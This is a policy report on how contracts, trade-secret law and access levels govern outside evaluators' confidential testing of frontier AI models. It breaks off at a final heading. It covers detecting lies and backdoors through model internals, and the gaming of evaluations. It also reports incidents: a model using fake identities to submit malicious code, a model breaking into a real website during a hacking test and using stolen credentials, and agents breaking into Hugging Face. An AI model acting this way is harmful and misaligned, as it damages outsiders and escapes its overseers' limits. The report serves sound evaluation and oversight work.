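# Legal mechanisms for giving outside evaluators confidential access to frontier AI models

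## Trade secrets, outside evaluators and why the two conflict

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. The companies that train such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep most of the models' inner workings confidential. Governments, customers and researchers want outside evaluators to test the models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, preferably before public release. Confidentiality and testing conflict because a thorough test often requires the evaluator to see information that the developer has spent heavily to keep secret.

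Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give two reasons for not leaving testing to the developer. Its staff can fall into groupthink and miss risks, and because the company is also racing to sell the model, its safety teams come under pressure to narrow their work or sign off early. Several of them work at organisations that carry out outside assessments, so they have a stake in the answer, but the same conflict of interest is a familiar reason for financial auditing. They also doubt that publishing everything would help. Developers already withhold details of how a model might assist a chemical or biological attack, because those details would also help an attacker, so someone has to review them in confidence.

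### What developers keep secret

The most valuable secret is usually the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's permission and train away its safeguards. Developers also guard the architecture (the design of the network), the training data, and the methods used to turn the data into a working product. A rival with enough of this knowledge could build a similar model without obtaining the weights. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) call this "capability reconstruction" and list it alongside outright theft in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI. The paper draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project.

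AI hardware and the software that runs it can also be trade secrets. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he had copied more than two thousand pages to a personal account. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, and none of the secrets the department listed was a model.

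Unreleased models are sensitive because competitors can learn from their abilities what is coming. Safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests, are sensitive because a precise description of a filter helps people get around it. The developer and the public therefore have largely the same interest in keeping safeguards secret.

Patents are the obvious alternative to secrecy, but a patent applicant has to publish the invention. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, from October 2026, attribute the rise in trade secret suits partly to weak intellectual-property protection for AI elsewhere in the law.

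### What they fear losing

A competitor can copy a model without breaking into the developer's systems. In distillation, it sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues note that the allegation concerned abuse of ordinary customer access. Giving an evaluator even the shallowest access therefore carries some risk if the evaluator can ask enough questions.

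Leaks worry developers more, because each new recipient adds people, passwords and computers that the developer does not control. In the case closest to outside evaluation, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the whole model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta had handed over the files with little to stop anyone from passing them on, so the leak is a much stronger argument against sending weights to outsiders than against letting them work on a model that stays on the developer's machines.

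In April 2026, Anthropic had a different kind of leak, involving its Mythos model, which it had restricted to about 40 organisations. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a handful of people in a private online chat reportedly gained access anyway, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They guessed the model's location from previously leaked information about the company's habits. David Lindner, a security executive, told the reporter that thousands of people probably had access across those organisations and that each addition made a leak more likely. The article mentions a contractor and a vendor's systems but no safety evaluator. Giving an evaluator a login still adds another route for this kind of leak.

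It is hard to say how often evaluators have leaked anything. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that not all of their real-world examples come from third-party evaluations and that some of the threats they map are hypothetical. They add that companies disclose few incidents, so the small number of public reports is only weak evidence that the danger is small.

A developer may fear bad publicity as much as a leak. After a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported in the trade press that an Anthropic model had used fake identities to submit malicious code to a public software site. Anthropic itself called the behaviour severe. The two fears call for different treatment, because keeping the weights from a rival protects an investment, while keeping an embarrassing result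 from the public defeats much of the purpose of outside testing. It is often hard to tell from a contract which of these a confidentiality clause is meant to do.

### The legal test for a trade secret

In the United States the federal test stands in section 1839 of Title 18, the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021) for its chapter on trade secrets. Almost any business or technical information can qualify, in any form of storage, if it meets two conditions:

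- the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret;
- it has actual or potential economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

Federal judges in the western states, where most American developers have their headquarters, can use the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined*. Under it, jurors decide whether the information is actually secret, whether its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, and whether the secrecy gives it value.

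The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), sets nearly the same test. Information must be secret, must have commercial value because it is secret, and must have been the subject of reasonable steps to keep it secret. The secret can be the exact combination of parts. An AI developer's training method can therefore be a secret even though researchers have published many of the individual techniques, as long as outsiders do not know how the developer combines them.

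Winston & Strawn's *EU Trade Secrets Directive*, a law firm's guide, notes that the Directive does not specify which steps to protect a secret count as "reasonable", and that a company unable to show any may lose its protection. The American definition doesn't list them either. For a developer, the obvious measures are to limit who can access the weights, record who does, and bind every recipient to confidentiality. If a developer gave an evaluator its files without a written agreement, anyone it later sued over its trade secrets could argue that it had not taken reasonable steps to protect them.

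The usual way to bind a recipient to secrecy is a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which Ius Mentis' *Legal protection of trade secrets*, a lay guide, defines as a contract to keep certain information secret. An NDA can be one-sided, where one party supplies information and the other keeps it secret, or mutual, where each party keeps the other's information secret. The contract normally defines what it covers, often by requiring a "confidential" label. Because it is a contract, it can also cover material that wouldn't meet the statutory definition of a trade secret, including a test result that is merely unwelcome.

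### Why showing a secret in confidence does not destroy it

A trade secret can remain protected after its holder shows it to an outsider. The leading American statement of this rule is the Supreme Court's 1974 opinion in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.*, which says that secrecy "is not lost" when the holder reveals the secret to someone in confidence, under an obligation not to use or disclose it. A division of Kewanee had spent over a million dollars learning to grow a 17-inch crystal for detecting radiation. Former employees, who had signed confidentiality agreements, formed or joined a competitor that grew one within about eight months of its founding. The Court stated the rule while deciding the main dispute, which was whether federal patent law displaced Ohio's trade-secret law. It held that patent law did not.

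Under section 1839, a person who learned a secret under a duty of confidence and then discloses or uses it without consent has misappropriated it. Under the Directive, disclosing a secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement is unlawful. A developer can therefore share a secret with an evaluator who signs an NDA without losing trade-secret protection, and can sue if the evaluator breaks the agreement. Trade-secret law alone does not forbid outside testing, so a developer that cites it as a complete bar is choosing to refuse access.

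The law is even more lenient toward people who only study a product. Reverse engineering, which means working backwards from a product to how its maker built it, is not an "improper means" under the American definition. The Directive likewise permits anyone to observe and test a publicly available product, though a valid contract can remove that freedom. A July 2026 appeals ruling also helps the accused. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reports that the court threw out a $40 million award because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that the accused company had to prove that the secrets could be discovered lawfully.

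Governments can also compel disclosure. The Directive does not affect rules that require companies to disclose trade secrets to public authorities, and it treats disclosure in a statutory audit as lawful, though the recipient's duties of confidentiality still apply. Forced publication, however, permanently ends the secrecy. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to post summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's argument that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public."

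The courts have not settled that case. On March 5, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator*, a law firm's commentary, stresses that the judge did not rule the law constitutional. xAI took its appeal to the Ninth Circuit on November 18, and the court had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Hattingh notes in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that Anthropic and OpenAI have posted their summaries. Whatever the outcome, xAI's objection is to public disclosure, and it has little force against disclosure to one evaluator who has promised confidentiality.

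Developers hesitate to give evaluators access mainly because the law protects them after a leak has happened. The Directive's preamble acknowledges that once a secret is public, its holder can never return to their position before the loss, and that courts should not enforce a ban on using information that has become public through no fault of the person using it. A developer could win damages from an evaluator who leaked its weights, but a small nonprofit could hardly repay the cost of training a frontier model. Preventing the leak therefore protects the developer better, and the easiest way to do that is to show the evaluator less.

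### Who the evaluators are, and what they see

The main government evaluators are UK AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the US Commerce Department and was founded as the US AI Safety Institute. Private evaluators are companies or nonprofits that test models under contract or by invitation. METR measures models' ability to carry out substantial tasks by themselves, Apollo Research tests whether models covertly pursue goals of their own, and Irregular specialises in cybersecurity.

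An auditor has a wider job. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" to mean checking a developer's safety claims and practices against a standard, which may involve company records and staff interviews as well as the model. Much of this is still a proposal, and they write that even the best current assessments lack features that are standard in older industries. Finally, unaffiliated researchers, at universities or on their own, have no agreement with the developer and test whatever any customer can use. They owe the developer no special duty of secrecy, but they get no special access and the company can close their accounts.

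What an evaluator can see falls into three broad levels:

- With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Hurel and colleagues also include fine-tuning here, in which the evaluator trains the model further on examples of its own.
- White-box access opens the weights and internals themselves, to read or to change. The evaluator can follow the calculations inside the network as it produces an answer.

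The labels are rough. Hurel and colleagues attach more documentation to each deeper level of access, but a developer could give its internal test reports to someone who has only black-box access, or open the weights without explaining anything. Depth and information should therefore be assessed separately when judging whether access was meaningful, along with time, freedom to report and effect.

### Evaluators have secrets too

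Evaluators also have secrets to keep from developers. Suppose an evaluator writes 500 questions to find out whether a model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen. If the developer sees the questions, it can train the model to refuse or fail those 500 without removing the underlying ability, so the score improves but the model is still dangerous. This can also happen by accident if the questions end up in the next round of training data. Government testers may hold even more sensitive secrets. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, reports on an exercise whose full results officials could hardly share freely with the company.

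Developers want to keep their model weights secret and evaluators want to keep their test questions secret, but running a test on either side's computers puts the other side's secret at risk. If the test runs on the developer's machines, the evaluator has to send its questions there, and the developer can record them. If it runs on the evaluator's machines, the developer has to hand over the weights. A mutual NDA forbids each side to misuse what it sees but does not stop either from seeing it. Specialised hardware may be able to prevent both sides from seeing each other's secrets.

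Developers, governments and researchers have several arrangements to choose from, some of them borrowed from older industries:

- contracts between developers and private evaluators;
- confidential submission to a government agency, as drug companies do with the US Food and Drug Administration;
- aviation's delegated review and protected safety reports;
- testing agreements with the US government;
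- testing by UK AISI;
- inspection in supervised rooms and research data centres;
- hardware enclaves, which can hide the model from the tester and the test from the developer;
- laws that require developers to admit outsiders;
- safe harbors, which protect good-faith researchers who have no agreement at all.

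## Deciding how much access a test needs

Before an evaluator and a developer choose between a contract, a supervised room and an enclave, they have to agree on what the evaluator needs to see. They can work this out from the conclusion the evaluator hopes to publish. In examples from Brundage and colleagues, an auditor who spent three weeks sending questions to a model could report finding no evidence that it reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. To confirm that the company followed its own rules for releasing a model, the auditor would need months, internal records and interviews with staff. Ruling out large secret training runs would require continuous records of the company's computing. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, range from about $300,000 for a few weeks of testing to several million dollars a year for continuous oversight.

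An evaluator should request the least access that supports the claim it wants to publish. It can't honestly publish the claim with less, and any additional access exposes the developer to unnecessary risk.

### What refusals hide

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and has 200 hazardous questions with known answers. The developer offers the model exactly as customers will get it. In this invented example, the model refuses 170 questions and answers 30, of which it gets 18 right. The evaluator can compute two scores:

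- 18 out of 200, or 9%, counting each refusal as a failure;
- 18 out of 30, or 60%, counting only the questions the model answered.

The 9% is a fair measure of how often someone who simply types in these questions gets a correct answer, but not of what the model knows, because the model might know the answers to all 170 refused questions or to none of them. Without refusals, its score could be anywhere from 9% to 94%. The 60% is a better guess at that score, but the refused questions are probably the more dangerous ones, and they may be harder or easier than the rest.

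To close that gap, the evaluator needs a "helpful-only" version of the model, one not trained to refuse, with the filters around it switched off. Asking the same version more questions would not be enough, and the evaluator does not need the weights. Access to the helpful-only version is still black-box and reveals little about how the developer built the model, but it gives the evaluator a more dangerous tool.

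SecureBio, an evaluator that specialises in biological risks, has had to deal with refusals in its own testing. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the questions on SecureBio's molecular biology test. On the questions it did answer, it scored higher than an unreleased OpenAI model that refused nothing and got 56.2%. According to the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio received several saved versions of a later OpenAI model, including a "railfree" (helpful-only) copy of the likely launch candidate.

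Sometimes an evaluator doesn't need a special version of the model. *Evaluating calibrated refusal* (2026) tested AI agents on biology tasks and found that most refusals came from the provider's filters, which acted before the agent began to reason. In such a case, the developer could switch off the filters for the evaluator's account and see how many refusals remain before preparing a special version.

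The safeguarded version is still worth testing, because that test shows how reliably the model refuses dangerous requests. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that a release decision needs results from both versions. If a model has dangerous abilities but refuses reliably, the developer may be able to offer it through a monitored service, but should not publish the weights. If a model has no dangerous abilities but refuses unreliably, it may be safe to release, though the developer needs better safeguards before its next model. An evaluator needs to test both versions to tell these cases apart.

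### The Access Levels

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) group such choices into three standard access levels, each including everything in the level before it. They wrote the paper partly because the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

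| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries before release, including to helpful-only and earlier versions; the model's written reasoning; filters on or off | Standing instructions and tools; topics in the training data; safeguards and how well they perform; assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a low-risk model |
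| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; probabilities of possible next words; the filters' responses | Detailed methods behind internal tests; technical settings | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 (white-box) | The network's internal calculations; fine-tuning toward any objective; the filters themselves | Contents of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | A release decision that depends on the result |

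AL1 gives evaluators more than the term "black-box" suggests. It would solve the refusal problem, and it allows four weeks of work, whereas outside evaluators of two Anthropic models in 2025 had one week.

Charnock and colleagues separate access, information and time because a surplus of one rarely makes up for a lack of another. An evaluator with the entire training dataset could still miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, if it could not look inside the network. An evaluator with only four days has little use for a thousand pages of documents. Charnock and colleagues accept that more of one can make up for a slight shortage of another. For instance, word probabilities let an evaluator reach a precise estimate from fewer samples, which saves time.

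A contract should list the items an evaluator can access instead of relying on the labels AL1 to AL3, which are not yet used consistently. Hurel and colleagues adopt the labels in their paper for RUSI, but they put the model's standing instructions and raw reasoning in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put them in AL1. An evaluator who signed for "AL1 access" could find that the developer had a different list in mind.

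### Whether deeper access finds more

The current debate goes back to Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. (Casper also co-wrote the Access Levels paper.) They make five complaints about testing from the outside:

- A model accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so testers guess which ones matter and miss rare failures.
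- Testers cannot study the parts separately, for example the filter apart from the model.
- The results depend on which questions the tester chooses, and can mislead if the developer has seen them.
- Explanations of why a model gave an answer are often wrong when they rest on inputs and outputs alone.
- The tests offer little help with repairs.

An evaluator with access to a model's internals can use the model's calculations to search for inputs that make it fail. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model to see whether an ability that training had suppressed comes back. Casper and colleagues give another example of the advantage, using sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor worries that a model gives different answers to conservatives and liberals. Without access to the internals, the auditor can only collect examples. If the auditor could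 show that the model's internal state contains no information about the user's politics, that would be much stronger evidence that the model does not pander to them.

*Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by mathbabe, a professional auditor of algorithms, bluntly disagrees with the paper. It argues that an audit establishes whether something is going wrong, and that finding out why is the engineers' job. Mathbabe's own audits use records of how a system treated real people, so they don't depend on guessing at inputs. This is persuasive for lenders and insurers, whose algorithms can be judged by their past decisions, but an unreleased frontier model has no past decisions, and the failures that worry evaluators most may not have happened yet. The argument for leaving the diagnosis to engineers holds up better, because a developer can decide to postpone a release without knowing which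 part of the network is at fault.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argued that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because it yields evidence about the actual system, and asked when an auditor needs more. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure this by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, the number of queries or transcripts it had, and how far it could see into the model, then compared the auditors' performance on three tasks.

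In the first task, the researchers built 1,650 small classifiers (programs that sort cases into two classes), and the auditor estimated how differently each one treated two groups of people. Allowing a reasonably large auditor up to 100 queries instead of 4 cut its average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the gap between groups runs from 0 to 1. Access to the classifiers' internals cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs.

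The second task was to catch a cheating developer, one that answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers scored each auditor by how often it ranked a random dishonest case as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors that saw only the final prediction stayed at about 0.5 however much data they had. Each additional level of access to the model's internals improved the score, except access to the middle layer of the network.

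The third task, detecting lies, used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and the same scoring:

| What the auditor had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |

Each additional layer added 0.01 or less. An evaluator looking for lies could therefore reasonably request one layer's calculations and many transcripts, but not the weights.

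Auditors with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on new kinds. For one new kind, deeper access made them worse, perhaps because they had learned the quirks of their training examples. A frontier evaluator would usually be looking for a kind of deception nobody has labelled in advance, so the 0.67 is more relevant. The study also did not test dangerous abilities, and a cleverer auditor might do better with the same access. The study is good evidence that the value of deeper access varies by question, but weak evidence about how much access a bioweapons or cyberattack test needs.

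Taken together, this work suggests a rough starting point for each kind of question:

| Safety question | Least access likely to answer it |
|---|---|
| How much harmful help does an ordinary user get? | Queries to the version customers will use |
| What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | Queries to a helpful-only version with filters off |
| Do the safeguards survive a determined attacker? | Queries to the finished product; the filters' responses speed up the search |
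| Could someone train the safeguards away? | Fine-tuning |
| Is the model lying or hiding an ability? | At least one internal layer, and caution about new kinds of deception |
| Did the developer follow its own safety rules? | Internal records and staff interviews |

### What each kind of access puts at risk

Once an evaluator knows what access it needs, it should expect the developer to ask what could go wrong. The Access–Risk Matrix of Hurel and colleagues is a checklist for that conversation. Google funded the project, which matters because Google would itself have to grant this kind of access. The project's experts also included staff of frontier developers. The matrix covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators.

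Its summary lists six types of access and seven risks, but the printed table has eight rows and an eighth column for weaponisation, the use of the model to do harm. Four of the seven risks are deliberate attacks on the model: theft of a working copy, reconstruction of its abilities, manipulation (a lasting change to the model) and jailbreaking (getting past the safeguards). The other three are accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the job ends.

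| Type of access | High | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Jailbreaking | Theft, weaponisation, stolen credentials, lingering access |
| Reading internals | Theft, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreaking, weaponisation, stolen credentials |
| Changing internals | Manipulation, jailbreaking, weaponisation, lingering access | Theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials |
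| Configuration | None | Jailbreaking, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, lingering access |
| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure | Manipulation, weaponisation, stolen credentials |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreaking, stolen credentials |
| Tools and connected systems | Lingering access | Jailbreaking |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, lingering access | Theft, manipulation, weaponisation, accidental exposure |

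A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without this type of access. The rating doesn't measure how likely the attack is. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings, which are expert judgements, indicative. Some of the attacks listed are also part of an evaluator's job. For example, queries rate high for jailbreaking, but testing safeguards means trying to jailbreak the model, and every customer will be able to send queries after release.

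The matrix and the Access Levels differ on the risk of fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2, which includes fine-tuning, "clearly within reach" for developers today and unlikely to pose significant security risks. Hurel and colleagues class fine-tuning as a way of changing the internals, the riskiest type of access in their matrix. Much of the disagreement disappears if we specify which copy of the model the evaluator is changing. Tampering with the model that serves customers would be disastrous, but if the evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's machines and the developer deletes it afterwards, customers never use the altered model. Hurel and colleagues themselves recommend isolating fine-tuning in this way. Someone could still misuse the altered copy while it exists.

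The security case for restricting access is strongest where a small disclosure reveals more than it seems to. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator can infer details of a model's size and design from its word probabilities. Deeper signals may let someone recover some of the weights. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising evaluators takes staff time, which matters to a company about to release a product.

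Casper and colleagues counter that an evaluator can run deep tests without taking anything away. A developer could let the evaluator submit analyses to run on the real model and return only the results, or have the evaluator work on site. Casper and colleagues call the remote version "de facto white-box" access and admit that designing an interface both flexible and secure is an unsolved problem. They also suggest that employees may pose a greater risk of leaking know-how than evaluators do, since rival developers regularly recruit one another's researchers.

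The case for widening access seems stronger overall, provided the access is for a particular test and the weights stay where they are. A leak mostly harms the developer, while much of the harm from a missed danger falls on the public, so a developer deciding alone will tend to offer too little access. Hurel and colleagues, despite writing about security, recommend that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation. A developer that refuses a request for access should therefore have to name the attack it fears and explain why narrower access, such as access for a limited time or to an isolated copy, would not prevent it.

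### Five questions for judging access

A useful test requires more than access to the model. The following five questions apply to any arrangement, whether based on a contract or a statute. Access is meaningful only if the answer to each is adequate for the safety question being tested.

- Depth: could the evaluator use or inspect the model in the ways the question required? For the bioweapons example, a helpful-only version is deep enough, and the weights of a version that still refuses would be an awkward substitute.
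- Time: did the evaluator have long enough to design tests, repeat failed ones and follow up surprises? Charnock and colleagues think three weeks or less usually rules this out. The version under test also has to be close to the one the developer releases, or the time is wasted.
- Information: did the evaluator know enough about the model, its safeguards and the developer's own tests to choose good experiments and interpret the results? An assertion that internal tests found nothing is worth less than the tests.
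- Freedom to report: could the evaluator publish its conclusions, including unwelcome ones, and describe the limits of its access? SecureBio has published its own reports on unreleased models, separately from the developers'. A developer has good reason to remove instructions for defeating a filter, but not the finding that the filter fails.
- Effect: did the findings reach the people deciding on release while they could still change the decision, and did those people act on them or explain why not? A fix that follows a report is suggestive, though the developer may already have planned it.

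An evaluator can do well on some of these and badly on others, as a recent inquiry shows. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, METR sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for six days. According to Goyal and colleagues, they worked on seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Being on site may have given them information no outsider could have obtained, but the terms restricted depth, time and freedom to report. The inquiry's effect depends on what OpenAI changed afterwards, which the terms of access do not determine.

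## Contracts between developers and private evaluators

A private evaluator usually gets access to an unreleased model by signing a contract with its developer, and few outsiders see the terms. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a comparison of publicly documented evaluation projects, judged access and independence from outward signs because the contract terms were secret. OpenAI is a partial exception, since its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with evaluators, mostly on confidentiality and publication. The best evidence about the other clauses comes from evaluators' own reports and a few cases in which something went wrong.

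### Scope and model version

The scope clause sets out what the evaluator may test, with which tools and for how long. With a fixed list of tests, the developer knows how many staff to assign and what information it will have to share, while an open-ended scope lets the evaluator investigate unexpected results. OpenAI describes its independent evaluations as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods to a particular risk. An open-ended scope seems better, as long as the contract fixes the safety question and the access in advance.

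The clause also has to specify which version of the model the evaluator will test. Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so an evaluator that starts early has more time but may test a version customers never use. One that waits for the final version may have only days. The contract can schedule most of the work on an early version and reserve a few days to repeat the key tests on the final one. It should also require the developer to disclose what it changed between the two versions.

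### Confidential information

OpenAI defines confidential information broadly, to include anything the evaluator learns about the company's business or technology, the evaluator's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. Another excerpt adds unreleased models and all their outputs, so if an evaluator discovers that an unreleased model gives good advice on growing a virus, that discovery is OpenAI's confidential information. The usual exceptions apply to information that is already public, that the evaluator already had, or that it properly received from someone else.

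A contract can define confidential information broadly, which protects unlabeled remarks made in meetings and avoids arguments about categories. Or it can list what is secret, such as weights, training methods and how filters work, and exclude the evaluator's conclusions and a description of its access. The list is better for the public, because a finding of "no evidence of danger" means little to readers who don't know what access the evaluator had.

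In one of OpenAI's contract excerpts, the confidentiality duty ends after two years, except that the evaluator must protect trade secrets for as long as they remain trade secrets. Another excerpt defines a non-public model as one that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. Under this definition, the launched version of a model stops being non-public at launch, but the helpful-only version remains non-public because developers never release it. Results from the helpful-only version are the better evidence of what the model can do, so an evaluator should ask for the same publication date for both sets of results.

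### Security duties

OpenAI requires evaluators to take "all actions reasonably necessary" to protect its information. A general standard like this adapts to new threats, but an evaluator may not find out whether it met the standard until after a leak. A list of specific measures is clearer, though a small research group might struggle to afford them.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) illustrates the safeguards a contract could list. METR sorts information into six levels of sensitivity. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see an unreleased model's answers, and they refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". They work from approved devices, and outside experts advise METR on security. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions. For example, they learn not to confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because a few such denials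 would reveal which models it can access.

METR had two security incidents in 2026. According to its notice of August 31, attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A contract should therefore require prompt notice of a breach as well as measures to prevent one.

Evaluators also need to protect the public from their tests. OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) describes an accident during Irregular's hacking exercises on a simulated network. Irregular told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. The fictional target shared its name with a real website. The model broke into the real site, then found credentials and used them to operate it. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees with evaluators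 on isolation, monitoring, conditions for stopping a test and notice of incidents. Contracts should cover all four, especially when the developer supplies a model with its safeguards lowered.

### Publication review

Publication review does more than any other clause to determine whether an evaluation is independent. The developer can ask for several different rights:

| Developer's right | Argument for | Argument against |
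|---|---|---|
| Read the draft and comment | Catches errors and accidental leaks | The developer cannot stop a leak it spots |
| Remove details on listed grounds | Protects trade secrets and keeps attack instructions private | The parties may disagree about what falls within the grounds |
| Delay publication | Keeps an unannounced model secret until launch | A long delay can make the report useless |
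| Approve or block the whole text | Gives the strongest protection against a permanent loss of secrecy | The developer can bury an unwelcome result |

OpenAI's published contract excerpts require an evaluator to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing its work. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause does not limit it to those grounds or set a deadline for a reply. OpenAI could therefore block a report by never replying.

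The developer has a legitimate concern, because an evaluator may not realise that a harmless-looking transcript reveals how the company trained the model. Allowing the developer to redact material on listed grounds would solve this problem without letting it veto the evaluator's conclusions.

A fair publication clause might give the developer ten business days to remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. If the developer doesn't reply by then, the evaluator may publish. The developer can point out factual errors, but the evaluator decides whether to correct them. A neutral expert bound by the same NDA settles disputes over redactions, and the evaluator can always say that the report has redactions and whether they matter. If the developer wants to delay the report until launch, the clause needs a final date for publication, because the developer might use the model internally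 for months and never release it.

### Payment and ownership of the tests

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, through direct payment, free use of its models or both, though some decline it. It never makes payment depend on the result. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but a paid evaluator may still hope that a favorable result will lead to another contract.

METR takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts large amounts of free model use. Its income comes mostly from donations, which it refuses from employees of frontier developers, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR can refuse fees because it has generous donors, and requiring every evaluator to do so would leave very few evaluators. Where the developer pays, the contract should fix the fee in advance and allow the evaluator to disclose it. The evaluator's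 report should also mention free model use, shareholdings and recent employment.

Ownership of the tests affects whether the evaluator can use them again. Under OpenAI's contract excerpts, an evaluator either keeps the right to use its work product for non-commercial research or receives a licence from OpenAI to do so. That could seriously restrict a company that sells similar tests to several developers. Such a company would do better to keep ownership of its questions and scoring methods and give the developer a right to use the results.

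The developer should also promise not to train on the evaluator's questions. OpenAI has offered some evaluators "zero-data retention", under which it does not store what they send. This protects the questions better than a promise not to misuse stored copies, although the evaluator still has to trust OpenAI to apply the setting.

### Liability and termination

A liability clause determines who pays if information leaks or a test damages someone else's property. A developer would like the evaluator to cover the whole loss, but a nonprofit could not pay for stolen weights and might refuse to sign if it were liable for them. A reasonable clause would cap the evaluator's liability for ordinary mistakes at an amount it can insure, with no cap for deliberate disclosure. The party that caused the failure should pay for damage to outsiders, as in Irregular's accident, so the contract has to specify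 who is responsible for isolating the model.

A developer needs to be able to cut off access within minutes if someone steals an evaluator's password. But if the developer can also end the contract whenever it likes, it can stop a test that is going badly for it. The contract could allow immediate suspension for a security incident and require notice and a reason for any other suspension or termination. The evaluator's rights to publish its findings and to keep enough records to defend them should survive termination.

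### Warning the authorities

A developer may decide to release a model even after an evaluator finds something dangerous. OpenAI's excerpts permit disclosures "required by law or court order", provided the evaluator tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding. This exception does not cover an evaluator who wants to warn a government voluntarily.

Under section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the US Code, an individual is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosures in court documents filed under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees and individual contractors. An employer that omits this notice cannot recover punitive damages or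 legal fees from that employee or contractor under the federal trade-secret statute.

The immunity has four gaps that matter to evaluators:

- It covers suspected violations of law, and a model that can help make a pathogen may not violate any.
- It protects individuals, so an evaluation company cannot be sure that it qualifies.
- It applies to American officials, which leaves out UK AISI and the European AI Office.
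- It gives immunity under trade-secret law, and a developer might still sue for breach of the NDA.

An evaluator can close these gaps by negotiating a clause that lets it disclose certain findings to named authorities, in confidence and without prior approval. The clause would cover any finding that the evaluator reasonably believes shows a serious danger to the public. False alarms would do the developer limited damage because they would reach only a few officials, in confidence.

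### What METR and Apollo Research obtained

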